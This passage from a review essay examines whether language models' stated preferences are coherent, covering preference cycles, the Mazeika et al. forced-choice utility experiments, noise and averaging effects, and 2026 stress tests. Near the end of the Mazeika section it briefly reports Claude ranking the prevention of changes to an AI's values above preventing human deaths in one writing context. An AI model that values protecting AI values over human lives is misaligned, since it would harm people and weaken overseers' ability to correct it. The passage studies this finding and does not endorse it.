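Uncertainty alone is not enough to produce a cycle, though. Suppose people disagree about whether taxes should be low, medium or high, but nobody ranks medium last. A greedy model that predicts their answers will never form a cycle, however evenly they are divided. If more than half prefer low to medium, those people all rank high last, so more than half also prefer low to high. The same reasoning rules out a cycle in the other direction. Goldstein's claim that a cycle will appear once a model spreads its probability over enough rankings is therefore too strong. He concedes elsewhere that how often models are incoherent will depend on whether those rankings largely agree.

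### One conversation or many

Goldstein's results apply when every question starts a new conversation. Within a single conversation the model can read its earlier answers, and he accepts that a very powerful model could then be coherent.

In the example with three authors, suppose the model has already chosen A over B in a conversation. It is then predicting someone who ranks the outcomes ABC or CAB, since the author who ranks them BCA would have chosen B. If it next chooses B over C, only ABC is left, and it will choose A over C. If it chooses C over B, only CAB is left, and it will choose C over A. Neither path leads to a cycle. The model never forms a cycle within a conversation, even though it always forms one across separate conversations if it answers greedily.

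This result requires authors to keep to one ranking throughout a text, and they don't always do so. Tversky describes a car buyer who accepts one accessory after another until a $2,089 car costs $2,593, and then decides he would rather have the car without accessories. A model that had learned from many such stories could produce the same cycle of preferences in a single conversation.

Goldstein therefore distinguishes two agents. The agent of the model would have to hold the same preferences across all conversations, while the agent of the context exists only within one conversation. He compares the agent of the context to a person who sticks to her earlier choices even when she now prefers something else. Thornley's rule of never choosing anything worse than an option already turned down also works only if the chooser remembers what she turned down.

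### Does the argument hold after post-training?

Goldstein says in a footnote that post-training is irrelevant. He is right that a chat model still produces its answers from probabilities over words, so his arithmetic still applies if those probabilities have the right pattern. But his reasons for expecting that pattern are about predicting text accurately, and post-training rewards other things. If annotators consistently prefer one answer, post-training can raise its probability far above its share in human writing.

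Some models do choose with near certainty. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how often models took a gamble instead of a sure amount. GPT-5.2 took the gamble in 99 per cent of trials when the gamble had the higher expected value and in 3 per cent when it had the lower. The figures for the older GPT-4o-mini were 83 and 54 per cent. GPT-5.2's results count against Goldstein's assumption of uncertainty, but only for choices that arithmetic can settle. When the two options had the same expected value, GPT-5.2 took the gamble 28 per cent of the time. It may have been uncertain, or it may have always taken some of these gambles and always refused others.

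A model can also avoid the losing bets by writing out its working before it answers. If it writes down the three views about the election and averages them, the most probable continuation is the averaged price. Each word still comes from a prediction, but the text contains the calculation that Goldstein says word prediction leaves out. So "never" is too strong for models with post-training. Goldstein is still right that a model with sensible probabilities can give incoherent answers when it answers each question separately and without writing out its working.

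Post-training may determine whether a standard of consistency applies to a model. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that a purely pretrained model does nothing wrong when it contradicts itself, because its task is to match its training text, which is full of contradictions. Once developers also train it to be truthful, contradictory answers become failures, since they cannot all be true.

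This argument is hard to extend from beliefs to preferences. Paris cannot be both in France and not in France, but a preference for A over B does not have to match any fact about the world. Training a model to be truthful might teach it to avoid contradiction in general, but it would not directly penalise a preference cycle.

### Consistency as part of a character

Perhaps the consistency belongs to a character the model portrays. As Goldstein summarises, Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that ChatGPT has no single fixed psychology and plays different characters in different contexts. The forum post *We Shouldn't Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational* calls any rationality that models show "only an imitation of the rationality they have seen".

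A chat model's answers may be consistent because the character it plays is consistent. A novelist can write consistent dialogue for a careful accountant without being consistent herself. Post-training gives the model a default character, a knowledgeable and helpful assistant, and readers expect such a person not to contradict herself. If so, the model's answers should become less consistent when a prompt asks for a scatterbrained character. Bini and colleagues found that telling models to decide rationally reduced their biases, which fits this view but also fits the simpler explanation that the instruction makes models calculate more carefully.

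A larger model should play every role better, so it should be more consistent as the accountant and more convincingly muddled as the uncle. If larger models formed fewer cycles in whatever role they were given, the character view would be much less plausible.

The view is compatible with a learned norm. The assistant might treat contradictions as mistakes and correct them, while the uncle, played by the same model, is not bothered by them. In ordinary use this would hardly matter, because the model nearly always plays the assistant. But a prompt that replaced the assistant with another character could also remove the norm.

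A model that has learned a norm of consistency, and plays a consistent character within each conversation, can still give conflicting answers across separate conversations. It can correct a conflict only if both answers are in its context, and when every question starts a new conversation, only one is. The character can also change between conversations, so the model may play someone who ranks the outcomes ABC in one and someone who ranks them CAB in the next.

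For a model's choices to be consistent across separate conversations, something has to stay the same between them, such as a ranking copied from text or a principle like "lives matter more than property", which gives the same answer whenever the model applies it. A norm of consistency might lead a model to rely on principles more often, since they can keep its answers consistent without it remembering earlier ones. Still, finding few preference cycles across separate conversations is better evidence of a stable ranking than of a norm.

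### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what to expect if each explanation were the main one. "Mixed prompts" means combining answers a model gives in different roles or under different instructions, and "incentives" means penalizing inconsistent choices within a task. The character view has no column of its own because a character could have a norm, a ranking or both. Under that view, the results should also change with the role.

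| | Outcome-driven optimisation | Learned norm | Inherited ranking | Measurement effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scale** | Fewer cycles if larger models generalise better from rewarded tasks | Larger models notice and correct more contradictions | Fewer cycles about outcomes people agree on; cycles remain where people's rankings combine into one | Cycles fall only as far as less noise or more averaging would predict |
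| **Rewording** | Choices stay the same when the results at stake do, especially in task-like questions | Choices agree when the model sees both wordings together | Choices stay the same for familiar outcomes, but shift if the wording suggests a different kind of author | Single answers shift, and averaging hides the shifts |
| **Mixed prompts** | Much the same ranking in every role | Consistency within each conversation, but possible cycles in the combined answers | No cycles if most roles share a ranking; possible cycles if they don't | Combined scores look orderly although single answers conflict |
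| **Incentives** | Fewer cycles where inconsistency has a cost | Corrections even where inconsistency costs nothing | Little change | Fewer cycles only if the model answers more carefully |
| **Base models** | Many cycles before training on rewarded tasks | Criticism of contradictions where the text calls for it | The shared ranking is already there | Noisy answers, with about as many cycles as the noise predicts |
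| **Reaction to being corrected** | A change if the conflict would lower reward | Real conflicts corrected, false complaints rejected, and later choices changed to match | No particular tendency to repair conflicts | The conflict often disappears when the question is simply repeated |

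## Forced-choice experiments: the finding that coherence grows with scale

Most of the evidence that coherence grows with scale comes from one set of experiments. Mazeika and colleagues, from the Center for AI Safety and two American universities, published them in February 2025 and presented a revised paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS later that year. They tested 18 open models, which anyone can download, and 5 proprietary ones. All 23 came out in 2024 or earlier, so even the strongest, such as GPT-4o, are now old. Later studies have repeated parts of the work on newer models.

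### How the experiments worked

The team compiled 500 short descriptions of things that might happen. Some were personal ("You receive a kayak"), some concerned the world (an asteroid devastates the Earth), and some concerned AI (Japan grants citizenship to a selection of AIs). In each prompt, the team told the model that two options "describe observations about the state of the world" and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model had to respond with only "A" or "B".

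Some models favour one answer letter whichever option it labels, so the team asked each question ten times with the options in one order and ten times in the other. If a model chose the kayak in 16 of the 20 answers, they recorded an 80 per cent preference for it.

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and the team asked each model about 8,965 of them, or 7 per cent. They began with random pairs and estimated utilities from the answers. Then they kept adding pairs whose outcomes had similar estimated utilities or had seldom appeared in earlier pairs. They tested the final estimates on a separate random set of pairs.

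The estimates came from a Thurstonian model, a kind of random utility model. It gives each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with mean μ and variance σ², instead of a single number. Every comparison draws one value from each curve, and the higher value wins. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The square root is then 1, and the model should choose x with probability Φ(1), or 84 per cent. If both variances fall to 0.125, the probability rises to Φ(2), or 98 per cent.

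The formula gives x more than a 50 per cent chance exactly when x has the higher mean. So the fitted majority choices can never form a cycle, and any cycle in the real answers makes the fit worse. The team therefore uses the quality of the fit to measure coherence.

### Fewer cycles and a better fit

In 92.0 per cent of the held-out pairs, GPT-4o's fitted utilities correctly predicted which option it would choose more often. For comparison, the NeurIPS version adds a simulated model that picks "A" or "B" at random, and the same procedure predicted 50.3 per cent of its choices.

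Mazeika and colleagues also drew random sets of three outcomes and estimated how often the choices among them formed a cycle. They report a rate below 1 per cent for the largest models. GPT-4o's rate works out at about 2.5 per cent, against 33 per cent for the random picker. Larger models were also more decisive. On average, GPT-4o gave its more frequent answer 90.3 per cent of the time, against 58.7 per cent for the random picker. The random picker's average is above 50 per cent because twenty random answers seldom split exactly ten to ten.

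"Scale" in these results means accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. MMLU accuracy correlated at 0.76 with the fit of the utilities, 0.87 with decisiveness and −0.79 with the logarithm of the cycle rate. But MMLU, like the forced-choice experiments, requires the model to answer with a letter. A small model that often fails to match its answer to the right letter will score low on the exam and give erratic preferences, so part of the correlation may come from the shared format.

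The team also looked inside three Llama models with linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity. They showed the models one outcome at a time and trained the probes to predict its utility. The probes did little better than chance on the smallest model, which had 1 billion parameters. On larger models, they were nearly as accurate as the utilities fitted directly to the choices. So a large model seems to represent something like a value for an outcome even without another outcome to compare it with. But this value may not be the model's own. A network needs some estimate of how much people would welcome an event to predict human writing, and the probes may have picked up that estimate.

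The NeurIPS version leaves these findings unchanged, but it moves several experiments to appendices and no longer calls the models' internal utilities "genuine" in its conclusion. It also adds a list of limitations. One is that each model supplies its own background assumptions, so a model that assumed cancer had already been cured might put a low value on news of a cure.

### Gambles, plans and open questions

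The spacing of the fitted utilities is also meaningful, because the distance between two means depends on how often the model picks one outcome over the other. The team could therefore test whether the models' choices fit expected utility. They added gambles such as a 50 per cent chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, estimated each gamble's utility from the model's choices, and compared it with the average utility of the prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The difference shrank as MMLU accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.87. When the model had to supply the probabilities itself, the correlation was −0.68. In one such case, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average for the possible candidates, weighted by their chances.

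This result is stronger evidence for expected utility than the low cycle rate is, because a model could rank 500 guaranteed outcomes without any cycles and still fail this test. But it is poor evidence about the cause, since a model could have learned to average prizes from textbooks or from rewarded maths problems, and larger models are better at arithmetic anyway.

In another experiment, the team wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting points and two endings. In one, Bob has a 70 per cent chance of promotion and a 30 per cent chance of burning out if he works hard, and a 20 per cent chance of promotion if he doesn't try. If promotion is worth 1 and burnout 0, working hard should be worth 0.7 and not trying 0.2. The utilities of larger models came closer to this pattern. When the team substituted unrealistic probabilities, under which hard work made promotion less likely, the fit was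 poor at every scale.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models value some outcomes as means to others. But people approve of hard work, so a model that had just copied their approval would also fit the realistic probabilities well and the unrealistic ones badly.

Someone can rank every outcome consistently in a survey and then ignore the ranking when she acts, so consistent answers don't establish utility maximisation. The team therefore asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time, which is well above chance if there are many paintings to choose from. But the utilities don't explain a large minority of the answers, and naming a painting is closer to stating another preference than to acting on one.

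### Why different models have similar rankings

As models improved, their utilities became more alike, even when different companies had built them. The team, which calls this utility convergence, treated each model's utilities as a list of numbers and measured how closely the lists matched. They suggest that pretraining on overlapping data causes the convergence.

A norm of consistency cannot explain this convergence by itself. There are more than 10^1,000 ways to rank 500 outcomes, all free of cycles, so two models that had learned only to avoid contradiction would be unlikely to end up with similar rankings. The convergence is therefore evidence that models inherit a ranking, and human text is the obvious source. They may also have learned a norm of consistency, but if the ranking they copied was already consistent, a norm is less needed to explain their coherence.

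The similarity could also come from post-training. The models on the team's list are all chat models, which developers train towards much the same helpful and harmless assistant. Comparing base models from different companies would show whether the similarity exists before that training.

Better measurement can also make two models' rankings look more alike, even when their underlying utilities were identical all along. If the utilities are identical but random error makes up half of the variation in each set of estimates, the estimates will have a correlation of only about 0.5. If error makes up a tenth of the variation, the correlation will be about 0.9.

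One result looks especially like something the models learned from people. The team offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum after a delay of up to five years. Larger models' choices more closely fitted a hyperbolic discount curve, on which money loses value quickly over the first few months of delay and more slowly after that. People tend to discount in the same way.

This can make preferences reverse as time passes. Suppose someone values a payment due in t months at its face value divided by 1 + 0.2t. She will take $1,000 now over $1,150 next month, because the larger sum is worth only $958 to her now. If both payments are a year further away, they are worth about $294 and $319, so she prefers to wait for the larger one. When the year is up, she will change her mind. An exponential discounter never does this, because each month of delay reduces value by the same proportion.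 If pressure to avoid costly inconsistency had shaped these choices, larger models should have moved towards the exponential curve, but they didn't.

Other rankings are harder to trace to views that people share. The team estimated how models trade lives in one country against lives in another. For each country, they fitted the utility of saving N people with the curve a ln(N) + b, then calculated how many people from different countries had equal utility. By this method, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The same model may deny valuing one country's people over another's when asked directly.

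Few people would endorse such a ranking, and it may depend on forcing the model to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) had a model rate similar comparisons on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, and the countries' scores became more uniform. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, a hierarchy of countries reappeared. If a model slightly favors some lives but would call them all equal when allowed to, a forced choice records only the slight preference.

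### Giving a model someone else's ranking

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to replace a model's utilities with those of a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people selected to represent the public. They simulated the assembly with the language model Llama 3.3 70B, which played six citizens for each question. The citizens had profiles drawn from US census data, and each voted for one of two outcomes.

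The team then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to reproduce the votes. If four of the six citizens chose option A, training pushed the model's probability of answering "A" towards two thirds. A second term in the loss kept the model's internal activity on ordinary text close to what it was before training. After training on 10,196 questions, the model agreed with the assembly's majority on 90.6 per cent of 2,550 new questions, up from 73.2 per cent.

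This training only taught the model to imitate votes, without rewarding good results or requiring it to correct contradictions. The model still learned preferences that extended to pairs it had not seen, so imitation is enough for a model to inherit a ranking, at least at this scale. But the new pairs used the same 373 outcomes, each of which had appeared in about 55 training questions on average. The model may have learned the assembly's opinion of each outcome without learning any principle that would cover new outcomes.

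The new ranking had less effect on open questions. The model named its highest-utility option 36.6 per cent of the time before the training and 30.0 per cent afterwards.

### How much of the trend could be noise?

Noise can make answers cyclic even when the ranking behind them is transitive. The earlier formula for the probability of a cycle, p(1 − p), equals e(1 − e), where e is the chance that noise flips an answer. This is the sum of the probabilities of two cases. If the model ranks A above B and B above C, it may correctly choose A over B and B over C but then choose C over A, with probability e(1 − e)². Or it may flip the first two answers and correctly choose A over C, with probability e²(1 − e). Less noise in the larger models' answers could therefore produce the whole trend, even if the smallest model had the same ranking as the largest.

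Averaging makes cycles rarer still. The table compares single answers with the majority of 20 answers, with ties broken at random.

| Chance that one answer flips | Cycles among single answers | Cycles among majorities of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 40% | 24% | 15% |
| 30% | 21% | 3% |
| 20% | 16% | 0.2% |

A model that gets 30% of its answers wrong would look chaotic if researchers asked each question once, but quite orderly if they asked each one 20 times. Cycle rates are therefore not comparable between studies that repeat their questions a different number of times.

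About one in ten of GPT-4o's answers differed from its majority choice. With e at 0.1, the formula predicts cycles in 9 per cent of cases, but the reported figure is about 2.5 per cent. The comparison is rough, since the random picker's 33 per cent is higher than the formula's 25. But there is good reason to expect fewer cycles than the formula predicts, because it assumes that every pair is equally hard, whereas real models are inconsistent mostly on close calls. Suppose a model sometimes picks a kayak over a horse and sometimes the reverse, but always picks either over an asteroid impact. Its answers about those three items will never form a cycle. A list that runs from coffee mugs to global devastation is full of easy comparisons, so it will produce few cycles in any model that understands the items.

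Noise cannot explain everything, because it can only disrupt a ranking that already exists. A model with a fixed but arbitrary answer to every pair would be completely decisive, yet about a quarter of its triples would be cycles. GPT-4o is decisive and has few cycles, so it must have something close to a real ranking. It is unclear whether the small models have one too. Researchers could find out by asking a small model each question several hundred times and counting the cycles among its majority answers. If the cycles nearly disappeared, the model would have had a ranking all along.

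Another possibility, which this test would miss, is that all chat models portray a consistent assistant but small ones portray it less accurately. A small model might then give the same mistaken answer every time, and repeating the question would not correct it. The models' answers would become more coherent with scale because the portrayal improved, even though the character was coherent from the start.

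### What it means when a model always answers "A"

When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car. They conclude that always answering "A" is how GPT-4o expresses indifference when it has to pick a letter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same with "B". Averaging over both orders counts this habit as a 50–50 preference, and the fitted utilities of many models then predict their choices much better.

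The better fit shows that models can have orderly preferences despite a bias towards one letter, but it doesn't show that they are indifferent. GPT-4o might instead have a gap in its preferences between the car and sums around $3,000. The small improvement test could tell the two apart. If GPT-4o is indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should prefer $3,100 to the car. If it still answers "A" in both orders, it probably has a gap. An increase to $10,000 is too large, because it could settle the choice in either case. The difference matters for the claim that larger models have more complete preferences, since gaps and indifference look the same after averaging.

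### Objections from readers

In an online debate soon after the paper appeared, one reader pointed out that a person who finds the question flawed, or would prefer to do nothing, might pick an option only because she has to. Her answer would then have little to do with her choices in real life. Defenders replied that behavioural economists often use forced choices, that a random utility model treats arbitrary picks as indifference, and that arbitrary answers would not have fitted expected utility so well. The critic accepted that the answers might be consistent within the experiment but doubted that the consistency would extend beyond it.

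The defenders are right that arbitrary answers could not have produced GPT-4o's 92 per cent. But a good fit on one kind of question is no evidence about other kinds. The critic also asked what would happen after a long conversation or under instructions to pursue a user's goals. One of the paper's authors answered that giving a model a different persona changes its values, as expected, but that the default persona's values are stable.

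The team tested this stability on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typos, changing the phrasing and option labels, and placing the questions after long records of programming work. The utilities stayed much the same, but none of these changes gives the model a reason to answer as someone else. When the team asked a model to play particular politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. A single model can therefore produce very different rankings, and the usual experiment measures the ranking of its default character.

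The same critic suggested that, without other information, a model may just predict what the median person in its training data would prefer. He added that some models quickly adopt whatever views the user seems to hold. The author called this a good point and agreed that models might adjust their values during a conversation. If the critic is right about the median person, the experiments have measured a ranking of preferences that the models inherited from their training data.

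### What later studies found

The decline in cycles also appears in newer models and with different questions. *AI Revealed Preferences* covered 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model chose which of two questions to answer and then had to answer it. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycles).

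This study treats a bias towards one position as a form of incoherence, whereas Mazeika's team averages it out. Without the six most biased models, the correlation for questions weakened to −0.60. In a second experiment, which used professional tasks instead of questions, removing the seven most biased models left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be chance. So a good part of the trend in that experiment may come from weak models that keep choosing the same position.

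The 20 models' rankings also tended to be similar. The typical rank correlation between two models, which is 1 when their rankings are identical, was 0.79 for categories of question and 0.53 for sectors of work. For work, weak models' rankings were closer to those of other weak models than to those of strong ones. Noise alone would not explain this, because if weak models were just noisier versions of strong ones, their rankings should be closer to strong models' rankings than to each other's. For example, if true signal made up half of the variation in weak models' scores and nine tenths in strong models' scores, the expected correlation would be 0.5 between two weak models and 0.67 between a weak and a strong one. So some preferences probably change as models improve. Because the study included no base models, it could not show which stage of training changes them.

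Other researchers have reused the original method. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applied it to all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios about education. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), the fitted utilities almost always rose with the number of people or animals saved. Ajayi and colleagues have built graded versions of the original outcomes to test whether such utilities extend to new cases.

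In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge to the idea that each model has one ranking. They asked five models to choose between the outcomes in every pair drawn from a set of 50, either with no context or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models could reason briefly before choosing. The overall order hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But on average 61 per cent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For a typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other was about 2.5 times as high in one context as in another.

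Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest number of statistically significant rank changes, and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, had the lowest. Their outcomes moved by about the same amount on average, 2.6 places for Claude and 2.7 for Llama, but Claude's steadier answers made its shifts easier to detect. Claude's exchange rates varied more, by a factor of 3.7 for a typical pair, compared with 1.7 for Llama.

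An inherited ranking would explain why the order was most consistent for world events such as nuclear war, which almost everyone ranks the same way, and less consistent for animals and human lives. Reddit users and school pupils write differently about contested subjects, and a model that has learned from both may change its ranking to suit the kind of text it is writing. In the school essay, for six of seven world regions, Claude ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three contexts.

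## Stress tests: do the preferences stay consistent when the questions change?

The forced-choice experiments fitted a ranking to a fixed list of outcomes and then tested it on other pairs from the same list. But someone with consistent values should also give predictable answers when one outcome gets slightly better, when the options are swapped, or when the question is about prices. Five studies from 2026 made changes like these. All five asked each question in a new conversation, so a model could not check an answer against its earlier ones.

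### Making one option better

Ajayi and colleagues took outcomes from the original list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step ladder with the original outcome in the middle. A ladder about a recession, for instance, would run from the deepest recession to the mildest. They then had GPT-5.5 put the steps in order and dropped every ladder where its order differed from the intended one. After this and two other checks, 100 ladders remained.

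Next they compared every step of every ladder with the same 30 other outcomes, asking each question 20 times, half of them with the options swapped. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the seven versions over one fixed alternative. The curve should never fall as the versions improve. A curve of 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90 per cent passes, but it would fail if the fifth figure were 48, because the model would have chosen a better version less often than a worse one.

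The table shows the share of curves that passed when models answered immediately and when they reasoned first.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped every model here except GLM-4.5. Among the GPT-5.4 models, it mattered more than size, since the smallest model with reasoning beat the largest without it. Mini also beat the standard model both with and without reasoning. The small Llama 3.1 8B passed 60.0 per cent of its curves without reasoning, about as many as the standard GPT-5.4 with it. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, might make the small model more coherent, but they did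 not test this.

When the models had to choose between two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time on average, and GPT-5.4 did so 99.0 per cent of the time without reasoning. So when one of a model's curves falls, the fall usually contradicts the model's own direct choices as well as the researchers' ranking.

The test is very strict, though, because a single answer out of 20 can decide it. A curve that stays at 100 per cent for six steps and ends at 95 fails. The average pass rate over all 16 model configurations was 59.5 per cent. If every step up a ladder had the same independent chance of a fall, a chance of only 8 per cent would produce that rate. Most falls need not involve a preference cycle either. If a model chooses the worse version over the alternative 90 per cent of the time and the better version 80 per cent of the time, its majority choices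 are still consistent. A cycle appears only if the curve falls from above 50 per cent to below it.

The models do much better on looser measures. The closest curve that never falls accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in a typical curve. A statistical test found a reliable upward trend in 77 per cent of curves. For 95 per cent of the ladders, knowing the step also helped to predict choices that the researchers had held back. So the models respond to improvements, but not reliably to each small one.

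The strict test is too lenient in one way, because flat curves pass. For example, a model that never chooses any version of the recession over a cure for cancer gets seven zeros and passes. Its choices are reasonable, but they are little evidence of consistency between finely graded options. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate but also notably flat average curves. With reasoning, only 58.0 per cent of its curves had a reliable upward trend, the lowest figure for any configuration. Reasoning also lowered this figure for all three GPT-5.4 models, from 77.2 to 66.3 per cent for the standard one. Part of the benefit of reasoning may therefore come from models firmly choosing or rejecting the alternative at every step, rather than tracking the steps more carefully.

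The study also included a base model, GLM-4.5 before any post-training. Only 10.1 per cent of its curves passed, but its results on the looser measures contradict the idea that coherence comes from post-training. Curves that never fall fitted its choices about as well as they fitted any other model's, and 87.4 per cent of its curves had a reliable trend. The low pass rate may come from how the researchers measured its choices. They read the base model's probabilities directly instead of counting its answers, and such probabilities almost never tie. Tiny rises and falls therefore appear where another model's counts would be flat, and a curve fails if it falls even once.

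If that is right, the model had already learned in pretraining roughly how much better each version is, which favours an inherited ranking over outcome-driven optimisation. Ajayi and colleagues also think the models have inherited regularities from text. They point out that pass rates without reasoning were lowest for personal freedom (38 per cent), where human writers disagree, and highest for life and species (68 per cent), where they mostly agree. But this is weak evidence, because only three ladders were about personal freedom and four about life and species.

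A norm-follower could have kept its answers about the seven versions consistent by judging them all on the same principle.

### Can one ranking and some noise explain the answers?

A fall on the ladder violates strong stochastic transitivity, a condition from decision theory. If a chooser picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, the condition requires it to pick A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. For example, if the rates are 70 and 80 per cent, the chooser must pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. On the ladder, A is the better version, B the worse one and C the alternative.

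The condition follows from the simplest random utility models, in which every item's score gets the same kind of noise. The chance of picking one item over another then depends only on the gap between their scores. A's score is further above C's than B's is, so A should beat C more reliably than B does.

Chawla and colleagues tested seven open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. Each model compared 50 items of four kinds, judging which joke is funnier, which of two people should be sacrificed when a car is out of control, which US city has more inhabitants, and which isotope has the longer half-life. The researchers labelled the options with random letters, worded the instructions in four ways and presented the options in both orders. Nearly every model violated the condition on nearly every set of items by more than sampling error could explain. The violations remained when the researchers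 looked at one wording and one order at a time.

They conclude that no single ranking with independent noise fits the data, and that this rules out the Thurstonian model Mazeika's team used. That conclusion is too broad, because the team's model allows some outcomes to have noisier utilities than others. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 1.5, 1 and 0, and variances of 8, 0.5 and 0.5. The model then predicts that A beats B 57 per cent of the time, B beats C 84 per cent, and A beats C only 70 per cent. This violates strong stochastic transitivity even though the model has a single ranking.

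Some violations are worse. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. The Thurstonian model can't produce such a cycle, even with unequal variances.

Chawla and colleagues propose instead that a model has several consistent rankings and uses one of them for each answer, as if Alice, Bob and Carol took turns to reply. When ranking k is in use, the probability of choosing item i over item j is

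α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) / (1 + e^(θ(j,k) − θ(i,k)))

where θ(i,k) is the score of item i in ranking k, and α(k) is the share of answers that the model decides by a coin flip. The overall probability is the average over the rankings, weighted by how often the model uses each. The researchers allowed up to five rankings and calculated an effective number of them. This number is 1 if a model always uses the same ranking, 2 if it uses two equally often, and about 1.4 if it uses one for 90 per cent of its answers and another for the rest.

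| | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |
| Humans | 2.6 | – | – | – |

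*The fitting procedure did not settle on a reliable answer.

The human figure, 2.57 before rounding, comes from many people's votes on the same kind of moral dilemma. A ranking that favours sparing children and pregnant women accounts for 59 per cent of the votes. Another, which favours sparing doctors, executives and people who obey the law, accounts for 26 per cent, and a third accounts for the rest. Gemma 4 31B had only one ranking, which resembled the most common human one (a correlation of 0.68). Four of the seven models had a higher effective number of rankings than the human voters combined.

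We would expect this if models inherit rankings from many authors who disagree. In most cases, mixtures also predicted choices about new pairs at least as well as a single ranking did, and they did much better for the moral dilemmas and half-lives. But half-lives are not a matter of values, and the "rankings" that DeepSeek-R1 14B used for cities look more like confusion about particular places. Denver, the 19th largest US city, came third in two of them and 41st in the most common one.

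A mixture of several rankings can't explain all the violations either. On half-lives, OLMo 3 7B had some of the largest violations in the study, yet the fitted mixture contained just one ranking. A model may instead judge different pairs by different features, like the buyer of Christmas ornaments. If so, its cycles would come from how it compares each pair rather than from inherited rankings.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether answers could come from a mixture of rankings. They gave five models two one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing at a time and asked which was morally worse. The descriptions covered seven moral principles, including physical care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. Seven principles make 21 pairs, so six levels of severity, two orders of presentation and five models gave 60 sets of 21 choices.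 The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so random sampling could not have caused any cycles they found.

In 36 of the 60 sets, the majority choices formed a single ranking of the principles. Random choices would do so in only about 0.2 per cent of sets. The test is demanding because flipping just one of the 21 choices in a perfect ranking creates a cycle, unless the two principles are next to each other in the ranking. Of these 36 sets, only 8 had every choice made with at least 90 per cent probability, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2.

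Only 13 sets fitted a mixture of rankings. In such a mixture, if 90 per cent of the rankings place A above B and 90 per cent place B above C, then at least 80 per cent do both and so place A above C. A model that picks A over B and B over C 90 per cent of the time, but A over C only 70 per cent of the time, cannot be drawing its answers from a mixture of rankings.

Chawla's team showed only that a mixture of several rankings usually predicts a model's choices better than a single ranking does, and the mixture could still be a wrong description of those choices. They also fitted their mixtures to answers pooled over different wordings and orders. Pooling can itself make answers look as if they came from a mixture of rankings, as the moral judgements show.

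### Changes that should make no difference

A wrong is equally bad whether it appears first or second. But when Wasson and colleagues swapped the order, the ranking or the cycles changed in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked violations of physical care as the worst of the seven with the descriptions in one order and as the second least bad with the order reversed. GPT-5.2 was the most stable model, but its results still changed in half of the cases.

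The instability disappeared when the researchers averaged each model's probabilities over both orders and all six levels of severity. Four of the five models then had a single ranking and also fitted a mixture. All four ranked violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad, as did most participants in an earlier study of people. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from their individual sets. Gemini 2.5 Flash's averages fitted a mixture, although none of its 12 individual sets did.

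A small example shows how averaging can do this.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| Second set | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 55% | 65% |

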